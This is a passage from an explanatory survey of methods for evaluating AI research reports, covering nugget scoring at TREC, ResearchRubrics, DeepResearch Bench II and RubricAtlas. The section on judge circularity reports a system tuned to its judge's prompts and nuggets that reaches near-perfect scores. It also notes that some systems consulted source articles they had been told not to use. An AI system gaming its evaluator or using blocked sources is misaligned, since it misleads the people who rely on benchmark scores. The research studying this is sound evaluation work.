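1. Another program, UMBRELA, has a language model grade how relevant each passage is to the question. Passages that are at least "related" go on to the next step.
2. GPT-4o works through these passages and updates a list of nuggets as it goes. Each nugget has at most 12 words, and the list has at most 30 nuggets.
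3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o reads an answer and gives each nugget one of three labels: support, partial support or no support.

Two scores follow:

- vital strict score = vital nuggets with full support ÷ all vital nuggets
- all strict score = nuggets with full support ÷ all nuggets

"Strict" means that a partially supported nugget gets no credit. The vital strict score is the main measure, and a system's score is its average over all questions.

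One question in the 2024 round, taken from Bing's search logs, was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". In the answer that Pradeep and colleagues use as an example, GPT-4o wrote that the rulers captured people inland, sold them to European traders at the coast and profited from this. These are five of the automatic nuggets, with the automatic verdicts:

| Nugget | Importance | Verdict |
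|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | vital | support |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more people | vital | no support |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partial support |
| The rulers' involvement was crucial for the scale of the trade | vital | support |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | okay | partial support |

On these five nuggets alone, the answer has a vital strict score of 2/4 and an all strict score of 2/5.

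The paper also shows five nuggets from a list that a NIST assessor had edited. The assessor found the only vital one, that the rulers sold slaves to European traders, in the answer. The assessor did not find the other four, which are that the rulers sold war captives, that they sold criminals, that they sold debtors, and that their actions did lasting harm to Africa. On this sample, the answer scores 1/1 on vital nuggets and 1/5 on all nuggets. Five nuggets are too few to judge an answer, but the example shows how much a score depends on how finely the list divides the subject.

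To score the three bus reports, suppose that purchase cost, running cost and range in cold weather are vital, while depot charging and lifetime emissions are okay:

| | Vital strict score | All strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Report A | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| Report B | 3/3 | 5/5 |
| Report C | 3/3 | 5/5 |

Report A covers purchase cost and lifetime emissions, but the emissions don't count toward its vital score. Key point recall gives every point the same weight. The labels reduce that problem, but somebody has to choose them. If the city cared more about emissions than running cost and swapped those two labels, report A's vital score would double to 2/3. Reports B and C still tie.

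### Agreement on systems and on single answers

The 2024 round had 301 questions, a collection of 113 million web passages and a limit of 400 words per answer. NIST's assessors had time to judge 45 runs on 56 questions. For 36 of these, they edited a list of nuggets that AutoNuggetizer had drafted. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves. The assessor responsible for each list also matched it to the answers by hand, without seeing any automatic verdicts.

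Pradeep and colleagues then ranked the 45 runs by their fully automatic scores and by the assessors' scores. For the vital strict score, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.887 with the edited lists and 0.727 with the lists written by hand. If there are no ties, the two rankings put about 94 percent of all pairs of runs in the same order with the edited lists, and about 86 percent with the handwritten ones.

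The lower figure is partly due to the smaller number of questions. With only 20 of the edited lists, tau was 0.826. The rest of the gap may come from the drafts, because an assessor who edits a machine's list is likely to end up with a similar one, and the automatic score would then be compared partly with itself. Pradeep and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that editing took about an hour per question, so the assessors weren't simply approving the drafts. The 0.727 figure is probably the fairer estimate of agreement with independent human work, though it depends on only 20 questions.

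Agreement between the automatic and human scores was much weaker when the answers to each question were ranked separately. The average tau per question was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the score and the type of list. At 0.36, the two methods order about 68 percent of pairs of answers the same way, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic method isn't adequate for diagnosing problems in individual answers.

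Automatic and human scores can agree on a system's average even when they disagree on single answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one system covers 50 percent of the vital nuggets on every question and another covers 40 percent, and the automatic score for each answer is typically off by 20 points in either direction. On a single question, the automatic scores rank the two systems correctly only about 64 percent of the time. Over 36 questions, the typical error in each system's average shrinks to about 3 points, and the ranking is correct about 98 percent of the time. Errors of 20 points on a single answer are easy to make because an edited list had about nine vital nuggets on average, so each disputed verdict moves the score by roughly 12 points.

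Errors that affect all systems equally don't change the ranking either. On the edited lists, GPT-4o rated 27 percent of the nuggets as fully supported, while the assessors rated 36 percent that way, mainly because GPT-4o assigned "partial support" more often. This lowers every system's score, but averaging would not remove a consistent bias toward one system.

### Keeping the human list

Pradeep and colleagues also tried automating only the matching. When GPT-4o matched answers against the assessors' edited lists, the average tau per question for the vital strict score rose from 0.490 to 0.662. The automatic and manual scores then use the same list of facts, so they can differ only in the verdicts on whether an answer contains them. Under the fully automatic method, an answer can also gain or lose points because the list covers firearms instead of debtors.

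This increase shows that people can decide what an answer should include without also having to match every answer to the list by hand. It doesn't show that human lists are better, because the comparison uses the human list as the standard.

Writing a list from scratch took an assessor about 2.5 hours per question, compared with one hour for editing a draft. Writing lists from scratch for the full set of 301 questions would take about 750 hours, and matching would take additional time. With 45 runs and about 14 nuggets per question, an assessor has to give more than 600 verdicts for each question. Every new system adds more verdicts, although the list needs to be written only once.

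Only one assessor worked on each question, so the study doesn't show how high tau could go. Tau between two assessors might not be much higher than 0.662.

### From 400 words to longer reports

Under a 400-word limit, a paragraph on the history of a bus manufacturer leaves less room for running costs, so a high score means that the system chose its content well. Deep research reports have no such limit. A typical Gemini report, at perhaps 7,000 words, can cover most of the nuggets simply by including a great deal. A list of 20 nuggets with at most 12 words each also contains at most 240 words, which is a lot compared with a 400-word answer but leaves most of a 7,000-word report unscored. The agreement between automatic and human scores found in 2024 therefore can't be assumed for long reports, and later TREC rounds have tested it only in part.

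The 2025 round replaced the search queries with requests of several sentences but kept the 400-word limit (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). On the 22 requests that assessors judged, automatic and human vital strict scores again agreed least when every step was automatic, somewhat better when assessors selected the relevant passages, and best when only the matching was automatic.

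This time, however, the language model was more lenient than the assessors. GPT-4.1 did the matching, and on the same edited lists it gave all 20 hand-scored runs a higher vital score than the assessors did, by about 9 points on average. The assessors' top run went from 0.39 to 0.48. The increase ranged from about 3 to 16 points, enough to move one run from sixth place to third. Pradeep and colleagues had warned that their finding about strictness might not hold for another model or prompt.

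Another 2025 track, RAGTIME, asked for reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. It set each request at two lengths, 2,000 and 10,000 characters, or roughly 300 and 1,600 words (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). The assessors wrote the nuggets as questions with answers, without help from a language model. A nugget counts only if the sentence that contains it has citations that support it.

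The assessors wrote an average of 16 nugget questions per request. In a trial run, a language model wrote 146 per request from passages that assessors had highlighted. It apparently turned nearly everything into a question instead of deciding what mattered, as a person writing a list has to. The assessors matched nuggets by hand only for the short reports. A language model compared the long reports with the human lists, so there are no human scores for checking the model's results.

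The 2026 round raised the limit to 1,024 words, and two of the participating teams have published their official results. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, submitted seven runs, and Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, submitted one run of written reports. For 25 requests, the organizers had one list of nuggets written by people and another written automatically. GPT-6.1 Sol did the matching for both. The table gives the vital strict scores of four of the runs:

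| Run | Average words | Human-written nuggets | Automatic nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMIT, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 937 | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| RMIT, with GLM-5 | 754 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| RMIT, with GPT-OSS and Qwen3 | 389 | 0.460 | 0.139 |
| DM-Lab | 996 | 0.461 | 0.077 |
| Median of all runs in the track | | 0.488 | 0.155 |

Two of the human lists have no vital nuggets, so even a perfect run could score only 0.92 on the human lists overall. The order of the four runs is nearly the same in both columns, which would give a high tau. But the run with GPT-5.6 Sol leads the one with GLM-5 by 13 points on the human lists and by 36 on the automatic ones. The better system costs about five times as much per report, and someone deciding whether it is worth the price would draw different conclusions from the two columns.

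Zendel and colleagues found that longer reports tended to score higher on the same request. The average rank correlation between length and coverage was 0.72 with the automatic nuggets, compared with 0.42 on a separate set of 17 requests with human-written rubrics. Length can't fully explain the scores, though, because DM-Lab's reports were the longest in the table and had the lowest automatic score. Neither paper explains the difference between the two lists. The automatic lists may cover many more small details, as the model's questions did in the RAGTIME trial run.

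DM-Lab's results also show that facts can get lost between the search and the report. The team's search results, submitted separately, contained 91 percent of the human-written nuggets, with okay nuggets counted at half weight. Its reports, written from the top 40 documents of the same search, contained only 46 percent of the vital nuggets.

### When a system resembles its judge

All of these comparisons assume that the systems weren't built to suit the judge. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested what happens when they are. Their concern is circularity, where a system and its evaluation share ideas, prompts or models, so a high score may reflect that overlap more than the quality of the report.

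The test used a system called Crucible, which first drafts its own list of questions that a report should answer. It then searches for documents and assembles the report from cited sentences that answer the questions. This is a reasonable way to write a report, but it closely resembles how the judge, Auto-ARGUE, scores one. Auto-ARGUE also scored the long RAGTIME reports. The 19 report requests came from a 2024 TREC track and were chosen because assessors had written the nuggets without a language model.

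Dietz and colleagues tested three kinds of inside knowledge:

- **What the judge measures.** Crucible scored at least 16 percent higher than Ginger, a similar system designed for a different evaluation, and up to twice as high on some measures. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the gain may not come from this knowledge alone.
- **The judge's prompts.** A version of Crucible that used the judge's own tests to discard weak sentences raised its citation support by 18 to 33 percent. Its coverage of the nuggets usually fell, because it could only remove sentences.
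- **The nuggets.** When Crucible had the assessors' list instead of its own, its coverage rose by 44 to 59 percent. With the prompts as well, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

Dietz and colleagues don't consider the near-perfect scores a real achievement. To see whether the reports had improved, they compared two reports on lawsuits against Bayer, one from the basic Crucible and one from the version with both the prompts and the nuggets. They couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts, but one of them found the citations in the second report more trustworthy, so part of the gain may be real. They read only one pair of reports and had built the system themselves, so the comparison can't establish whether the reports improved.

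This can happen even if the nuggets don't leak. Without seeing the assessors' list, Crucible generated one of the questions on it, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Such overlap is probably greater when a language model also drafts the evaluators' list. Many developers may benefit from it without intending to. For instance, several of Zendel and colleagues' 2026 runs began by having a model list up to eight things the answer must contain.

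Results from TREC 2025 suggest that an automatic judge can lose its ability to tell systems apart when they filter their output with the judge's own test. In RAGTIME, filtering citations this way raised Crucible's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, versions of Crucible varied much more, from 0.59 to 0.80, although the tasks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

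Dietz and colleagues cite an experiment with UMBRELA, the program that selects passages for AutoNuggetizer. UMBRELA's tau with human assessors was 0.89 on ordinary systems but fell to 0.63 when the systems used UMBRELA to reorder their own search results. The 45 runs of 2024 can therefore show only that AutoNuggetizer worked for the systems of that year.

Dietz and colleagues propose blind evaluation as the main remedy, in which developers submit their software to a platform that runs it without revealing the prompts or nuggets. They also suggest judging with several prompts and keeping some models in reserve for the evaluation. In TREC Auto-Judge, researchers submit automatic judges that score anonymized runs from four TREC 2025 tracks, and the organizers test these judges by comparing the resulting rankings with the official ones using Kendall's tau.

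Keeping a list secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. The outdated points about used cars in DeepResearchGym were found only because Ning and colleagues had published the list.

### Human-written nuggets and points to avoid

Human review of a machine's draft is a weak safeguard if reviewers tend to accept what they see. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls this tendency the rubber-stamp effect and proposes that experts decide what matters before they see any suggestions. The language model would then only reword their nuggets and look for them in the reports.

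In the prototype, an expert reads reports from several systems in random order and without the systems' names. The expert highlights important passages or writes notes, and the model turns each note into a clearly worded question, or nugget, that the expert can edit. The program shows which reports the nugget matches and quotes the matching passages. If a nugget matches every report, or none, the expert can reword it before adding it to the list.

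Each nugget is classed as "must have", "should have" or "avoid". The first two resemble "vital" and "okay". A nugget to avoid, or anti-nugget, is wrong, off-topic or otherwise unwanted information that lowers the score of any report containing it. For the bus reports, one might be the claim that cold weather has no effect on range. If a "must have" nugget is worth two points, a "should have" nugget one point and an anti-nugget minus two, report A gets 3 of 8 points and report B gets all 8. If report B also made the false claim about cold weather, its score would drop to 6.

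DeepResearchGym's contradiction score catches some of the same errors, but only when a report contradicts a point on the list. An anti-nugget can also cover a false statement with no true counterpart on the list, but someone has to anticipate that statement, so anti-nuggets work best for common misconceptions. They wouldn't reliably catch report C's contradiction either. For example, an anti-nugget against recommending diesel buses would also penalize a report whose figures justified that recommendation.

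Dietz describes a working prototype but no experiment that compares its lists with others. Starting from the systems' own reports may also miss information that every system leaves out. If no report mentions the capacity of the local power grid, for example, the expert has no passage about it to highlight and may not think of it.

### Nuggets and what readers prefer

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers choose the answer with more nuggets. It used 5,103 comparisons from Search Arena, a website where people ask a question, receive answers from two AI systems with web search, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. AutoNuggetizer, now using GPT-4.1, wrote about 12.5 nuggets per question and matched them to the answers. Answers received credit for partial support, and vital and okay nuggets counted equally. Two answers whose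 scores differed by 0.07 or less were treated as tied.

When users preferred one answer, the nugget scores gave the same winner 54.7 or 52.5 percent of the time, depending on which of the two positions the winner was in. These figures understate the agreement because the nugget scores could also result in a tie. When ties in either the user preferences or the nugget scores are excluded, the two agreed about 70 percent of the time.

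GPT-4.1, judging directly without nuggets, picked the users' winner more often than the nugget method did, in about two thirds of cases. But it almost never called a tie, and it also picked the loser more often, 1,102 times compared with 817. When it chose a winner, it agreed with users about 68 percent of the time, so the two methods were about equally reliable.

The nugget scores matched users' choices best on questions that require a lot of knowledge, which are the closest to research questions. They differed from those choices most often on ambiguous questions. For example, one user typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered history and nutrition, and the other varieties and cooking. The user preferred the second, although the first had the higher nugget score.

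The nuggets came partly from the two answers, because many of the cited web pages were missing or unreadable. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues left out the web pages, agreement with users hardly changed. They see this as a sign that the method still works without outside sources. But a list drawn only from two answers can't contain anything that both omit, and it may include their errors as nuggets. Such a list can help explain why a reader preferred one answer to the other, but it can't show whether either was complete.

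TREC 2026 allows a similar comparison with assessors on longer texts. On the 17 requests with human-written rubrics, Zendel and colleagues' run with GPT-5.6 Sol covered slightly more of the vital items than their run with GLM-5 (0.892 against 0.853). Yet when assessors compared reports side by side, the GLM-5 run did better on 13 of the 17 requests. On a request about school safety, the GLM-5 run covered a quarter of the vital items but won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other reports. The GPT-5.6 Sol run covered three quarters of them and won 6 of 14.

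The GLM-5 reports were easier to read, with about 22 words per sentence compared with 35. This may have helped, but assessors' preference for GLM-5 wasn't strongest on the requests where readability differed most.

On the other 25 requests, the assessors wrote their own nuggets before comparing the reports, and this time they rated the GPT-5.6 Sol run higher. They had just listed what a report should contain, so they may have noticed omissions that the first group missed. But the requests were also different, and the gap between the two runs was small enough to be due to chance.

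## Criteria written by experts: ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II

Nuggets and key points are pieces of information, so a list of them can't check whether a report's recommendation fits its figures or whether a reader can find the costs. A rubric criterion can. It is one item on a marking list for a particular question, and it can require anything that a grader is able to recognize in a text. A list for the bus question might include:

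- an unstated requirement: the report mentions that mechanics need new training, although the city didn't ask about this
- a comparison: the report gives the costs of diesel and electric buses over the same number of years
- a justified inference: the report works out how many buses the city needs from their range in winter, not from the range in a brochure
- a usable layout: one table shows the costs of both options

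ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II have a separate list of criteria for each question, whereas in DEER, Han and colleagues grade every report against the same expert-developed rubric. People wrote the ResearchRubrics lists from scratch, while the DeepResearch Bench II lists come from published articles by experts.

### How ResearchRubrics works

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 prompts on subjects ranging from machine learning and history to consumer advice. Each prompt has 20 to 43 criteria, 2,593 in total. The work took more than 2,800 hours, about 28 per prompt.

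Three people worked on each prompt. The first wrote the prompt and its criteria, the second sent them back with comments until they were good enough, and the third made the final changes. No language model suggested any criteria, because people who review a model's draft may stay too close to it.

The people the paper calls experts have a strong background in science or technology and are good at designing tasks. They chose subjects they were familiar with but didn't necessarily specialize in, so a transport economist might write quite a different list for the bus question.

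One prompt is about whether social media has done society more good or more harm. Three of its criteria, slightly shortened, are:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society, such as mental health or politics | +5 |
| Mentions a policy or regulatory response in at least one area | +3 |
| Makes sweeping statements, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 |

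Weights range from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory, and a response that fails one is fundamentally flawed or even harmful. The rest are optional and separate strong responses from adequate ones. This resembles the distinction between vital and okay nuggets, except that negative weights can also penalize faults.

An LLM judge gives each criterion a verdict of 1 (satisfied), 0.5 (partially satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied). The score for a report is then:

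- score = Σ (weight × verdict) ÷ Σ positive weights

In the paper's example, a response meets the first criterion, misses the second and partly commits the fault described in the third. Its weighted sum is 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 out of a possible 8, a score of 0.375.

Sharma and colleagues also tried two-level grading, which treats "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This makes grading stricter about merits but more lenient about faults. In this example, the fault no longer lowers the response's score, which rises to 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625.

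The formula adds up the results for all criteria, so a report can fail a mandatory criterion and still score well. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a score of 60 percent could mean dangerous gaps in the core content or just a lack of polish. Someone choosing a system would need a separate score for the mandatory criteria.

### Three criteria for the bus reports

Bus reports B and C are identical except for the recommendation, so only criteria that involve the recommendation can separate them. Suppose that the figures in both reports show electric buses to be cheaper over their lifetime. Report B recommends buying them, while report C recommends keeping the diesel buses and gives no other reason. Three criteria would distinguish the reports:

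1. The recommendation is consistent with the report's own cost figures (+5).
2. The report recommends electric buses because their lower running cost outweighs their higher purchase price (+3).
3. The report recommends the more expensive option without naming a benefit that justifies the extra cost (−4).

If each of the five key points is also worth 3 points, the maximum is 23:

| | Key points | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score |
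|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11 ÷ 23 = 0.48 |
| Report B | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 23 ÷ 23 = 1.00 |
| Report C | 15 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 11 ÷ 23 = 0.48 |

Reports B and C tied on FActScore, key point recall and the nugget scores, but here report B scores twice as high as report C. Reports A and C now tie, although report A lacks information and report C draws the wrong conclusion from the information it has. The city would have to read the individual verdicts to learn which problem a report has. Different weights would break the tie. A reviewer might also object that criteria 1 and 3 penalize the same fault twice.

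Criterion 2 is riskier than criterion 1 because it contains the answer. A good report on a city with cheap diesel and expensive electricity could reach the opposite conclusion, and it would then fail criterion 2 despite meeting criterion 1.

### Scores on ResearchRubrics

Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial systems in late 2025:

| | Three-level score | Two-level score | Average words |
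|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7 | 61.5 | 7,519 |
| OpenAI | 66.4 | 59.7 | 6,270 |
| Perplexity | 56.6 | 48.7 | 1,829 |

The paper attributes most of the lost points to missed implicit context and poor reasoning about retrieved material. In an average task, 45 to 49 percent of the failed criteria were unstated requirements and 25 to 29 percent required the report to connect several pieces of information, depending on the system and the grading.

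These are shares of the failures, not failure rates, so they depend on how many criteria of each type there are. Unstated requirements make up 39 percent of all criteria, so the systems failed them only somewhat more often than average. References may well be a weak point, although the paper counts them among the systems' strengths because they account for less than 20 percent of failures. Only 3.5 percent of criteria concern references, yet these accounted for 12 to 17 percent of the failures in the tasks that included them.

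Sharma and colleagues also rate the difficulty of each prompt on three scales:

| Scale | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: topics or sources to combine | 1 | 2 to 5 | more than 5, or clearly separate fields |
| Nesting: reasoning steps that depend on each other | 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or more |
| Exploration: important factors that the prompt leaves open | none | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |

The bus question would rate high on breadth because it involves engineering, finance and emissions. It would also rate high on nesting, because the range determines the number of buses, which determines the number of chargers and then the cost. It would rate at least medium on exploration, because the city hasn't given its budget or routes.

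Scores in ResearchRubrics drop only mildly on prompts with many reasoning steps, though the paper describes the drops as sharp. Between the groups of prompts with the fewest and the most reasoning steps, Gemini's score fell from 71.9 to 66.1, OpenAI's from 69.1 to 64.9 and Perplexity's from 59.3 to 55.9. Breadth made about as much difference for Gemini and OpenAI but almost none for Perplexity. These comparisons are rough because only 13 prompts are high on breadth.

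### How well judges match people

Nine annotators graded the 303 reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of three LLM judges. They measured agreement by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. It was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grading levels, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell systems apart. The systems finished in the same order under both schemes. But agreement dropped partly because three verdicts are harder to match than two. If the verdicts were equally common, random guessing would give about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. The paper's headline scores of up to 67.7 percent use three-level grading, where the judges and people agreed less.

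Relative to the number of criteria of each type, disagreements were slightly more common on criteria about references and about connecting information. Criterion 1 in the bus example is about connecting information. To grade it, the judge has to find the cost figures and compare them with a recommendation that may be thousands of words away.

The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Short examples in brackets, such as the names of relevant laws, raised two-level agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a language model rewrote the criteria in more detail, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automatic expansion can't replace expert work, but they tested only one way of doing it. They prompted the model to write a single sentence of about 100 words for each criterion, which would be hard for anyone to apply. If the annotators graded only the original wording,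 as seems likely, any change in a criterion's meaning would also look like an error by the judge.

### DeepResearch Bench II: criteria that contain the answer

The judge doesn't search the web, so under a criterion such as "gives the purchase price of an electric bus" it may accept any plausible price, including an invented one. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to ResearchRubrics and similar benchmarks in *DeepResearch Bench II*. Their own criteria must state the required content. For example, a criterion about why small cities lose workers has to name the cause, a mismatch in the structure of jobs, instead of just asking whether the report gives reasons. Each criterion must also be essential to the task and check only one fact or inference.

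The benchmark has 132 tasks in 22 domains, half in English and half in Chinese. For each task, the researchers looked for an open-access article by experts, usually a review that draws on many sources. They then produced the criteria in four steps:

1. A language model extracts a task and a list of yes-or-no criteria from the article.
2. A judge applies the list to the article itself. If the article meets fewer than 90 percent of the criteria for information or analysis, the model starts again, because it has probably invented some of them.
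3. Annotators remove criteria that are redundant or illogical and clarify the wording.
4. Specialists in the subject review and revise the tasks and criteria, which took more than 400 hours in total.

This produced 9,430 criteria, or about 71 per task. An average task has 53 criteria for information recall (whether the report found the relevant facts), 13 for analysis (whether it drew the right conclusions) and 6 for presentation. A report's score is the share of criteria it meets, without weights or partial credit.

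The table gives results from November 2025 for six of the eight systems. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the three parts equal weight.

| | Information recall | Analysis | Presentation | Total | Average of the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 40.0 | 49.9 | 89.2 | 45.4 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.1 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 51.9 | 90.2 | 42.0 | 59.0 |
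| Grok | 33.5 | 42.5 | 91.4 | 39.2 | 55.8 |
| Perplexity | 33.1 | 44.5 | 79.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| Tongyi | 23.0 | 35.9 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 48.3 |

Presentation scores are high, but the presentation criteria mostly concern format and layout. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria don't test whether a report suits its reader's knowledge. Information recall makes up about three quarters of all criteria, so it largely determines the total score. If each category counted equally, Gemini 3 Pro would narrowly overtake OpenAI.

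In November 2025, no system met half of the criteria. Mercor, an AI evaluation company, has a more recent leaderboard for *DeepResearch Bench II*, on which the highest score is 56.1 percent. Mercor uses 130 of the 132 tasks, probably leaving out the two whose source articles don't allow commercial use. Its figure is close to comparable with the earlier ones if the judge is equally strict.

Systems score much lower on DeepResearch Bench II than on ResearchRubrics. Perplexity, for example, got 38.6 rather than 56.6. Both the tasks and the criteria differ, and stating a particular finding is harder than addressing a topic. Because the people who write the criteria decide how hard they are to meet, low scores can't show fundamental limits in how the systems are built, though Sharma and colleagues take low scores on several benchmarks as a sign of such limits.

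Criteria that state the answer seem easier to judge. On ten reports that people had graded, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict 91.8 percent of the time, or about six errors per report. GPT-5 was right 88.4 percent of the time. The judge read 50 criteria at a time, which cost about 25 cents per task. Reading five at a time raised the cost to 83 cents and did not improve accuracy.

A system could also score well by finding the article that the criteria came from. Li and colleagues told the systems not to use it, and the evaluation code for *DeepResearch Bench II* (2025) gives no credit for a point that relies on a blocked source. Some systems consulted the articles anyway. A system may also have seen an article in training, or may find its conclusions in later work that cites it.

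The criteria of both benchmarks are public, so developers have to keep them away from the system they are testing. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which uses both benchmarks, describes a protocol that gives the system only the task and reserves the criteria for scoring.

### Cost

A city could not spend 28 hours of expert time on a marking list for every report it wanted to check. Benchmarks with expert-written criteria also tend to be small. *ProfBench* (2025), which covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, has only 80 tasks. It explains that each task takes a long time and that suitable professionals are hard to recruit.

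DeepResearch Bench II needs less expert time because its experts revise criteria instead of writing them. Its 400 hours of review come to about three hours per task, or two and a half minutes per criterion, compared with more than an hour per criterion for ResearchRubrics. But the revised criteria may stay closer to what the language model proposed.

According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ResearchQA has 21,400 questions in 75 fields and about 7.5 criteria per question, drawn partly from survey papers and partly from a model's own knowledge. That is enough to compare systems across many subjects, but seven or eight criteria can't cover much of a long report.

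Another option is to train a model to write the criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used criteria from such a model to train a deep research system. The system then scored higher on DeepResearch Bench than versions trained with criteria from GPT-5 or with general criteria written by people. The comparison didn't include question-specific lists written by experts, so it doesn't show that the generated criteria could replace them.

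### Ageing

Criteria that state the answer go out of date fastest. "States that a battery costs $115 per kilowatt-hour" lets the judge check the price but may be wrong within months. "Gives the current price of a battery" can stay on a list for years, but it doesn't give the judge a price to check against. ResearchRubrics mostly avoids outdated criteria by naming topics and giving correct answers as examples. It tells the judge that the examples are not exhaustive, so a report can get credit for mentioning a law that passed after the list was written.

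Li and colleagues keep their criteria valid by requiring tasks on fast-changing subjects to specify the period that the article covers. These tasks therefore test whether a system can reconstruct what experts knew at the time, while most people want to know how things stand now.

### One expert's view

DeepResearch Bench II takes all the criteria for each task from a single expert's article. Li and colleagues describe the low scores as a gap between AI systems and human experts, but they compare the systems only with the article that supplied the criteria. A list of criteria passes the second step only if that article meets at least 90 percent of the criteria for information and analysis. Another expert's article on the same question might score much lower. Without scores for such articles, nobody knows how much of the gap is due to quality and how much to legitimate differences in emphasis.

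These differences can be large, since a single expert report typically covered only about half of the full checklist in *RubricAtlas*. When the researchers graded AI reports only on questions from the expert report that the task was based on, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the ranking from the full checklist. Tau was 0.81 with the same number of questions chosen at random, so having fewer questions doesn't fully explain the lower figure.

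Scores were also about 10 points higher on questions from the task's own source report, compared with about 1 point on random ones, possibly because the task steers systems toward the subjects its source emphasizes. If so, a list from one article is a fairer way to grade its own task than the objection implies, though still a poor measure of what experts in general would want.

ResearchRubrics doesn't depend on one article, but the three people who agree on a list of criteria can also miss things. They don't have to be specialists, so they may be more likely than a specialist to overlook an unusual but decisive point, such as the capacity of the local power grid.

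### Length

Longer reports have more chances to meet a criterion. On ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score was 0.20 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, and weaker for Perplexity. Even at 0.28, length accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in one system's scores. Perplexity's reports were a quarter as long as Gemini's and scored about five sixths as high.

Sharma and colleagues think that longer reports score higher mainly because they contain more information. They acknowledge that the judges might also favor length itself, and that only an experiment that varies the length but not the information could settle this.

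RubricAtlas partly tested whether padding raises scores. Adding 40 percent more irrelevant or repeated text to 30 reports did not detectably raise their scores. The test could rule out only gains of more than about 3 points, and it didn't include vague sentences on the right subject, which are a more likely form of padding.

Padding may go unpenalized, even if it earns no points. ResearchRubrics can include a negative criterion for long-winded or irrelevant text, but DeepResearch Bench II penalizes such text only if a presentation criterion covers it. A reader with ten minutes might prefer a report that meets 40 criteria in 2,000 words to one that meets 45 in 8,000.

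### Many small items

On a list of 71 equally weighted criteria, each is worth 1.4 points. If one of them concerns the recommendation, report C would score 1.4 points lower than report B. A report would lose about as much for leaving out a single date, though a city official would consider that a less serious fault.

Looking at the parts separately helps. With 13 criteria for analysis, the same fault would lower report C's analysis score by about 8 points. Weighting the criteria also helps, but only to a limited extent. If a ResearchRubrics list has 26 positive criteria with an average weight of 3, a mandatory criterion with a weight of 5 makes up only 6 percent of the total weight.

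A stricter solution would be to fail any report that doesn't meet every mandatory criterion, however well it does otherwise. Examiners sometimes do this, but the ResearchRubrics formula doesn't. Such a rule would make each verdict on a mandatory criterion much more important, and the judges aren't accurate enough for that.

Another solution is to group the criteria, so that 20 details about one subject don't count 20 times. *DRBench Pro* arranges its criteria in a tree for a similar reason, and RubricAtlas groups its criteria by the question they help to answer.

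### RubricAtlas: one list for many reports

RubricAtlas tries to reduce the cost by writing one list of criteria for each type of report. The researchers collected 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, such as reports on how oil and gas producers operate and what they are worth. A typical type has 30 reports.

For each type, a language model identifies the questions that the reports try to answer and matches similar ones. It normally drops a question if fewer than three reports address it. It then works out what a good answer must deliver, without naming a company or date, and divides this into yes-or-no checks. This produces 921 questions with 8,160 checks.

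One question about oil and gas producers is which capabilities give a company an advantage over its competitors, and whether that advantage can last. It appeared in 14 of 21 reports, each on a different company. A good answer has to name measurable capabilities, compare them with those of named competitors, and explain what could preserve or erode the advantage. A report that compares the company only with the industry average gets no credit for the comparison.

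A similar list for cities replacing their vehicles might require a comparison of lifetime costs, a test under the worst operating conditions and a plan for the depot. Any city could use the list for electric buses, hydrogen buses or trams.

A question's score is the average over the things its answer must deliver, regardless of how many checks each has. A report's score is a weighted average over its questions, so dividing a subject into more checks doesn't give it more influence. Questions that fewer than half of the expert reports address count twice as much as common ones, because the researchers consider them a sign of deeper analysis. This choice affects the ranking, since Claude Opus 5.5 came first of ten models overall but GLM-5.3 came first when only the common questions counted.

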